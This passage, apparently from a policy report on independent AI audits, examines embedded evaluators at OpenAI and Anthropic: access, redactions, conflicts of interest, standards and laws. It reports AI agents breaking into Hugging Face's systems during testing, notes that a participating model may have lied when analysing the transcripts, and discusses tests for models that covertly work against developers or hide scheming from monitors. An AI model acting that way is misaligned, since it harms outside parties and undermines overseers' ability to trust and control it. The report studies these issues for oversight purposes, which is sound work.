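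Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this dispute to argue that interpretability research itself needs auditing, and they blame the conflict on differences in method. But Stander had copied the earlier set-up, and Wu's account suggests that where each team stopped its analysis mattered at least as much.

Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative review, which would supplement the usual review before publication. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and small corrections on a shared platform at any time, and get public credit for work that now brings little prestige. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would flag claims that depend on something found to be false. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues describe it as an experiment.

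It would help less with commercial audits. The dispute about permutations ended because anyone could train the same networks and check. If an auditor examines a secret model under a confidentiality agreement, no third team can check the findings as Wu's did unless the contract allows it.

### Ways to narrow the choices

An auditor can limit its own freedom by making predictions about inputs it hasn't yet examined. Suppose it thinks one component of the shopping assistant switches off the bias during tests. It could predict that suppressing this component will raise Brand A's share of recommendations in 200 new test-like conversations and leave it unchanged in 200 ordinary ones. It could also predict that an equally large change in a random direction won't raise the share in either set. If the predictions fail, the auditor has to drop the explanation, or revise it and test it on more conversations.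 This is a much harder test than finding an intervention that fits an existing explanation, which even the wrong theory of permutations could pass.

To check its method against a random baseline, the auditor runs the whole analysis again on a model with scrambled weights. If the results look just as meaningful, the original results are not evidence of anything the real model learned. A random baseline can't show that a label is right, because a component can reflect real learning and still be mislabeled.

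Scientists in other fields also use pre-registration, recording the hypothesis, the data and the method of analysis before seeing the results. Pre-registration would have required the auditor of the lie probe to commit to a layer, a test and a threshold in advance. The auditor could still have picked the easier test, but couldn't have run both and reported only the better score. Lan and colleagues briefly mention pre-registration as something their system could help check.

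Pre-registration is harder when auditors don't know what they are looking for, as with a hidden objective, because a rigid plan would stop them from following up a surprising clue. They could explore half of their conversations freely, write down what they think they have found, and test it on the other half. For choices with no clear right answer, they could run every reasonable combination and publish the full range of results, much as Natarajan and colleagues did with their 2,000 probes. Readers are harder to mislead when they can see that the lie probe's scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.86, rather than only the highest score.

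None of these methods fully protects an auditor from a deceptive developer. Research has shown that a developer can make an explanation look acceptable without changing the model's behaviour. An auditor should therefore choose its own test inputs and check its explanation against what the model does.

None of these studies measured whether payment shifts interpretability findings, because none varied who hired the analyst. They show how much an analyst's choices could bias the findings, but the evidence that a paying client would cause such bias comes from other professions. Researchers could test this directly by adapting the experiment in which accountants judged the purchase of a failing football team. They would give many analysts the same model and tools, tell half that the developer had hired them and half that a customer had, and compare the labels the analysts chose and how soon they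 stopped investigating. If the model had a planted flaw, the researchers would also know which analysts were right.

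## Case reports: outside assessors inside AI companies in 2026

In the second half of 2026, outside assessors began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and several published the terms they had accepted. Most study records, tests and monitoring systems. Only one, the start-up Goodfire, is assigned mainly to study a model's internal computations. All of them depend on a developer for access and evidence, and the developer usually has some control over what they publish. An interpretability auditor would be in much the same position.

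### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

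The researchers were due to spend two days on site at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had put the data together, and again after their second draft noted that the data was incomplete. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and on the third they received 1,196, some of which they already had. If an assessor can publicly report that it received incomplete data, the developer has a reason to provide the rest.

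The researchers also tested whether any transcripts were still missing. They took 100 random messages from a separate record of the agents' communications and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Wirecard's auditor had no such check when it accepted screenshots of a bank balance, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the separate record used here.

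OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would probably care more about these omitted questions than about the sequence of events in July.

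The investigators could not query the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model afterward, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could still read what the agents had written, but an interpretability auditor could have done almost nothing, because probes and steering both require running the model.

METR took no payment, which is its standard policy. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out that the model lied in its analysis.

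OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. The private version of the report had more than 100, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This assurance goes further than a financial auditor's standard wording, but readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important.

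OpenAI commented on more than redactions, and the researchers changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

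That footnote is rare direct evidence of the pressure DeAngelo's theory predicts, and it comes from an unpaid assessor. METR's motive was partly public-spirited, since a harsh report could leave the public with fewer investigations later. An assessor can soften its wording for that reason as easily as for money, and may find the conflict of interest harder to recognise. By admitting the problem, METR at least gave readers a reason to examine the report's tone.

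### The September pledges

Both companies had let outsiders test their models before. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident became public, the companies promised much more.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea.

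Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Apollo therefore concluded on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, though it accepted less access from OpenAI seven weeks later.

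Access to employees does little to help outside assessors if the employees are afraid to talk. Two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, it dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator looking into the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three dispute this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. One says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sets out both accounts and argues that the company punished the sharing it had promised.

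Koch and two co-authors wrote as critics who help AI whistleblowers, and outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Even so, OpenAI's other employees may become more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### The dispute over publication

While both companies were publicly promising editorial independence, they were privately seeking significant power over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators who had worked inside one company would take its methods to another. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

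The fear is reasonable, because the details readers need to judge a finding may also help a rival. If an assessor finds that a new training method makes a model more deceptive, for example, readers need to know what the method is, but a rival could use that information to copy it. Another person who knew of earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

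The companies' positions changed during the talks. According to the sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. A firm new to Anthropic must get its reports approved until it knows the company's models better. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any large cuts.

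Anthropic's rule for new firms makes some sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misread a result. It also means an evaluator has to work under Anthropic's approval for a while to earn the right to publish freely. If Anthropic has to approve conclusions as well as confidential details, an evaluator that wants that right has a reason to avoid disagreeing with Anthropic early on.

### Who examines what

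Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access, and OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November. The assessors' assignments differ widely.

| Developer and assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
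| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI, Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
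| Anthropic, METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up its research | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk team |
| Anthropic, Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic |

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

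Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit in form because it tests four stated claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo could find evidence against each claim.

Apollo Research has already worked with OpenAI, the company it will be examining. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project as building on earlier joint work that stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but its staff may also have to criticise methods they once worked on with people who now sit near them.

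### Selection, pay and time

In every case the developer chose its assessor. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but an assessor might not propose the company's harshest critic if it expects the company to object.

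Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR's policy is similar. These arrangements remove the fee but still let the developer choose the assessor. In a laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, the choice of assessor made a detectable difference, while the fee on its own did not.

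The projects are short. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment that would use broader access, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI therefore has valuable access it could withhold while Transluce is writing its first report.

### Access and conversations with staff

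Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Ordinary penetration test reports leave this information out. Publishing it could expose the kind of narrow scope that British testers complained about.

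METR seems to have better access at Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff work on company hardware in a company workspace and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rule may well deter employees who have concerns about a colleague or manager from contacting Apollo.

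Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. In the shopping assistant example, an embedded assessor who heard from an engineer that Brand A had supplied part of the training data could publish this under Apollo's terms only if the assessor found the data or the developer attested to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

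Attestation protects OpenAI from an assessor who repeats office gossip as fact. It could also make a report more reliable, because the company would be on record if it confirmed something false. But attestation is most likely to fail for the information that embedded assessors are best placed to hear, such as an engineer's doubts about a decision that nobody wrote down.

### Redactions, disputes and cooling-off periods

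OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can similarly disclose significant redactions.

Under a stricter term of its agreement, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce's terms had applied to that investigation, the public report could not have covered the model responsible for most of what happened.

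The public will see only part of Transluce's findings, but the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive all of them. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact there, then with executives and the committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. This process is better than letting the team under assessment settle disputes. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governing body, and many financial auditors told Cohen and colleagues that managers had strong influence even where a board committee was formally in charge.

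OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move to a job where they could misuse what they know or be rewarded for leniency. The KPMG case shows why a wait can be useful, because PCAOB inspectors' secret lists reached the firm they were inspecting. However, cooling-off periods apply only to individuals, so they don't stop an assessing organisation from being lenient in the hope of being invited back.

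METR has agreed to work with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if either company adopted the rule against assessors serving two developers at once, it can't have applied the rule to whole organisations. This is probably good, because few groups can do this work and an assessor with only one developer to visit would be easier to pressure.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR published the first substantial report from these arrangements on 5 November. It was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Some people fear that this speedup could lead to AI systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can control. Three weeks earlier, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) had reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions.

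Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

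METR kept control of its verdict, but readers can't check how it got there because evidence was redacted. This is a serious loss because, as METR acknowledges, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to put it together. Another team might have weighed it differently.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

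Access to a private version of Anthropic's report also allowed a comparison with the public version that no outsider could have made. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

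A reader would take the public wording, "not yet", to mean that Anthropic was confident it had not reached the figure. The wording was not false, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but a reviewer with only the public report would have had no reason to object. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings led to concern among AI researchers and calls for new regulation, so an assessment can have an effect even when most of its evidence is missing.

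### Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is the closest of these cases to an interpretability audit. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's own software platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. They mainly aim to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience and will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses.

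Ai2 is a research institute that publishes its models along with the data and code behind them. In September it described how Goodfire had used these materials to study preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements.

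If a developer did this work on the biased shopping assistant, it might find the examples that taught the model to favour Brand A. Ai2's openness also lets other researchers repeat Goodfire's analysis. At OpenAI, they would need the company's permission to see the model and its training data.

### Two ways to read the arrangement

There is a case for treating Goodfire as an independent auditor. OpenAI presents it as one of four assessors that will independently evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers are not OpenAI employees, have expertise few other groups have, and can publish. The company also has other possible customers, and its backers include OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so it probably doesn't need OpenAI's approval to survive.

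Goodfire may instead be providing technical help. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra interpretability research. The published description supports this view. An audit tests a claim for people who rely on the answer. Apollo has four claims to test and must give the public two reports, whereas Goodfire has a type of work to do for readers inside OpenAI. Goodfire has promised to publish learnings and findings, but this doesn't commit it to a conclusion about any particular model.

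Technical help may well make OpenAI's models safer than an audit would. Finding and removing a hidden objective does more good than writing an audit report that nobody acts on. But there is a problem if OpenAI or anyone else later cites Goodfire's presence as evidence that an outsider has checked the models. Desai's objection to firms that design safety controls and then assess them would then apply to Goodfire. If Goodfire helps to fix a training run in December and examines the resulting model in March, an unfavourable finding would also be a criticism of its own work.

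Goodfire's publications should help show whether it is acting as an auditor or a contractor. An auditor would report the claims it tested, including any that failed, and any problems OpenAI had not fixed. A contractor would be more likely to publish case studies in which its tools found a fault and OpenAI's researchers repaired it. Those case studies could be accurate, but readers would learn little from them about how many faults remain.

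### What Goodfire could gain or lose

Goodfire's use of its own software adds a commercial interest. A striking finding in one of OpenAI's models would be excellent advertising for the platform, so Goodfire has more reason than most auditors to look hard, and also more reason to believe its tools when they find something. An analyst with a product to sell may be slower to test it on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues tested autoencoders. If only Goodfire can operate the platform, a second team will struggle to repeat the work, even with access to the model.

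A possible sale of Goodfire is a much larger financial interest. As OpenAI's staff tried to understand the summer's security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

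Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Mowshowitz invites readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, because a company that only wanted to please OpenAI for money could have accepted. But OpenAI could make another offer. At a price of $5 billion, even a 1% chance of a sale is worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners, probably far more than they would earn from any single assessment.

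OpenAI would want to buy a company whose tools find real faults, so the prospect of a sale gives Goodfire a strong reason to find them and tell OpenAI's researchers, but no such reason to tell the public. In terms of DeAngelo's two probabilities, a possible sale could raise d, the chance that Goodfire finds a flaw, and lower r, the chance that the flaw appears in a public report. The public could then get a reassuring summary that omits flaws OpenAI knows about.

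Anthropic's backing could instead push Goodfire toward harsher findings about OpenAI, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might gain from damaging news about it. The effect depends on the size of Anthropic's stake and whether Anthropic has any say in Goodfire's decisions. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's situation is different because its investor is a rival of the company it is assessing. OpenAI let Goodfire in anyway, which suggests that it was not very worried about leaks to Anthropic or bias in Anthropic's favour.

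None of this shows that Goodfire has held anything back. It has several competing incentives, and nobody outside the two companies knows how strong each one is.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture is a consultancy, unlike METR or Goodfire. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to look for weaknesses and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report.

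Anthropic appears to be paying for the work. Stan links to an earlier story in The Next Web. According to its headline, Anthropic is paying its evaluator but says the system shouldn't work this way.

Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic counts this as a qualification because Accenture knows how its clients use models in practice, but it is also a conflict of interest. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's model, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If Faculty finds a serious flaw in Claude, the rest of Accenture may find those services harder to sell.

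Accenture's position resembles that of Arthur Andersen at Enron, which paid Andersen for consulting and could have stopped. But most of Accenture's income from Claude presumably comes from its own clients, who would be angry if it sold them a model it knew to be faulty. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business. Still, the people who run a single account can depend on it even when the firm does not, as Moore and colleagues pointed out about audit partners.

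Anthropic's independence criteria came four weeks after the Accenture announcement. An evaluator that a developer pays, and whose parent company sells services built on the developer's model, meets the rule against dependence only if the sums involved are small compared with the rest of its business. That may be true for a firm of Accenture's size, but it is less obviously true for Faculty.

### Critics of OpenAI's programme

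Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx sees talking to staff as a way for outsiders to find their blind spots.

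When Marks and colleagues had auditors search a model for a hidden objective, the auditors did best with access to the training data, because they didn't know what to look for and could search the data for clues. Internal messages could serve the same purpose. If an engineer had written in March that the shopping assistant "keeps plugging Brand A", an assessor who read the message would know what to look for in the model.

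OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and they can use a set process to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That is consistent with Von Arx's complaint, because assessors can have deep access in a few areas without having any in others.

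Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, that the four assessors are credible and that their subjects are worth investigating. But he also says the programme doesn't meet the commitment of 12 September, and that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning that earlier pledge. Both points seem right. The accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so a company can easily satisfy it while breaking a stronger promise.

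Apollo's own change of position is harder to interpret. It may have reasoned that it would learn more from four months of limited access than from refusing on principle, and that the right to explain those limits publicly would keep readers from being misled. But an assessor that had begun to favour its client would give the same explanation.

### Why these cases can't measure bias

Under auditor capture, an assessor's report would differ from what it would have reported under other terms. In Gujarat, researchers could measure that difference because they assigned auditors at random and sent other engineers to repeat the readings. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their assessors and negotiated separate terms with each, and no second team has published a replication of the assessors' work.

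METR has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but differences between its findings at the two companies are still hard to interpret. If METR reports more problems at OpenAI, OpenAI's models may be worse, METR may have looked at a different stage of training, or one company may have redacted more. The Gujarat comparisons of the same audit firm's work at different plants avoided this problem because the plants had been assigned at random.

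METR's disagreement with Anthropic is only modest evidence that METR is independent, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader thinks METR is equally likely to be unbiased or mildly biased towards the developers it visits. If an unbiased assessor would publish a disagreement like this one half the time, and a mildly biased one a quarter of the time, the disagreement raises the chance that METR is unbiased from 50% to 67%. If the biased assessor would publish it 40% of the time, perhaps because a small criticism makes the rest of the report more believable, the chance rises only to 56%.

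METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and that finding matters more to the public than the one they disagreed on. If METR was slightly too generous, the error could be in that finding, and readers can't check without the redacted evidence.

The footnote in the Hugging Face report shows that concern for relationships affected some drafting decisions, but not how much milder the report became or whether the changes made it less accurate. Removing an angry adjective and removing an important doubt would both count as judgement calls about tone.

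So far, OpenAI's four agreements show the terms but almost nothing about results. Transluce has just begun its six weeks, and Apollo has most of its four months left. Their reports may reveal refused requests, missing attestations and redactions that mattered. If a report has none of these, OpenAI may have been generous, or the assessor may have asked only for what it expected to get.

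## Rules for commissioning, scoping and checking an audit

OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated separate terms with each of their assessors because no standard contract exists for this work. Several groups have proposed terms for one, and some laws now cover some of the same issues. Most of these proposals and laws concern a company's general safety practices, so an interpretability audit also needs its own terms about models, tools and evidence.

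### Proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI systems, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms for outside assessments. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. Following the standard, SecureBio doesn't let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for those questions.

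The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, proposes terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. These evaluators would have the same access as senior risk staff, private conversations with employees and direct contact with the board. Developers could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security. An evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture would probably fail this condition at Anthropic because it sells services built on Claude. Funding would also continue after an unflattering report, which an ordinary contract between a developer and its auditor doesn't guarantee.

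*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. AAL-2 gives them more non-public information and a wider view of the company's risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers generally to start at AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, and the leading ones to aim for AAL-2 soon. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. If they are right, no interpretability audit can currently rule out that the developer secretly substituted a different model, and the audit report should say so.

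Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants assessors to test safety claims, which it defines as specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. Developers should state which risks and conditions a claim covers, what it assumes and where it stops applying. A safety case combines several claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it has to state what risk remains. OpenAI wants assessors to check both the evidence and whether staff followed the conditions the safety case depends on.

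OpenAI's principles also give developers time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense when a report would show attackers how to exploit a flaw, but without a deadline a developer could hold back an embarrassing report indefinitely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every three months, including any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. It also recommends that the developer publish a response and an action plan.

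Many of the people who wrote these proposals work for evaluators, which would gain from better access and mandatory audits. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and an AI insurance company. Developers' own proposals leave them more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Both sides draw mainly on experience in other industries, so the evidence for each rule has to come from there or from interpretability research.

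### What the law requires

| Rule | Status | Outside check | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | The developer, if it uses one |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law passed in 2026 | Yearly audit of compliance with the law | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Model evaluations by qualified outsiders, with exceptions | The developer |
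| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill before the US Congress | Yearly compliance audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | The developer, from a list of licensed firms for the continuing assessment |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

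The EU code gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that companies that sign it ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate their models. The code makes exceptions if a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often, because so few teams can do interpretability work. Companies must also keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

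Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The developer and auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the results. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

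Verifiers would send each report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording before the government saw the findings. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a state or federal official thought the redactions went too far, the department could compare them with the full text.

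LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. If it passes, it will bar states from imposing their own audit requirements of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the California and Illinois laws among the bill's targets.

None of these rules requires anyone to examine a model's internal computations. The yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act would review procedures, so the developer of the biased shopping assistant could pass it by following an inadequate framework. A licensed verifier could request access to the model if its assessment reasonably required it, so the bill would allow an interpretability audit but not ensure one.

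### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Developers now choose their auditors and often pay them. Some auditors set their own limits on this arrangement. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a market-rate fee and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and bars staff with a financial interest in such an organisation from working on its evaluation.

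These limits remove the most obvious rewards for a clean report, but the auditor may still want the developer to hire it again. A developer could follow Apollo's norms and the FRONTIER Act's payment rules and still replace an auditor that found a hidden objective. The bill's ban on financial interests could also fail to cover acquisition talks, because neither company needs to own any of the other during them.

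Having the developer pay for an audit requires no new institution, and the developer can quickly find a team that suits its model. In the laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, payment by the firm had no detectable effect unless the firm also chose the auditor. Letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor would therefore probably have more effect than changing who pays.

A pooled levy would change both. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. At an assumed fee of $500,000 per audit, $5 million a year from each of the White House accord's six signatories would pay for 60 audits a year. If the fund also assigned auditors without regard to their past findings, reporting a flaw would no longer raise an auditor's chance of dismissal, so p in the earlier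 comparison would be zero.

Gujarat's experiment provides the best evidence for this model, but it is indirect for AI, and back-checks were part of the same reform.

The main objection is that few teams have the necessary expertise. If only five teams can audit a frontier model and two have ties to its developer, the developer knows that one of the other three will get the job and can offer all three research access or future work. The fund's independence also depends on who runs it. Tech Policy Press suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, but the forum's members are the companies under audit. An independent board would be better, with contributions set by a formula so that a developer couldn't withhold its money after a bad report.

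Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to people they hadn't chosen. They could be allowed to object to an auditor for a specific security reason, but the fund would decide whether the reason was good enough. Without the fund's review, a developer could reject auditors until it got the one it wanted.

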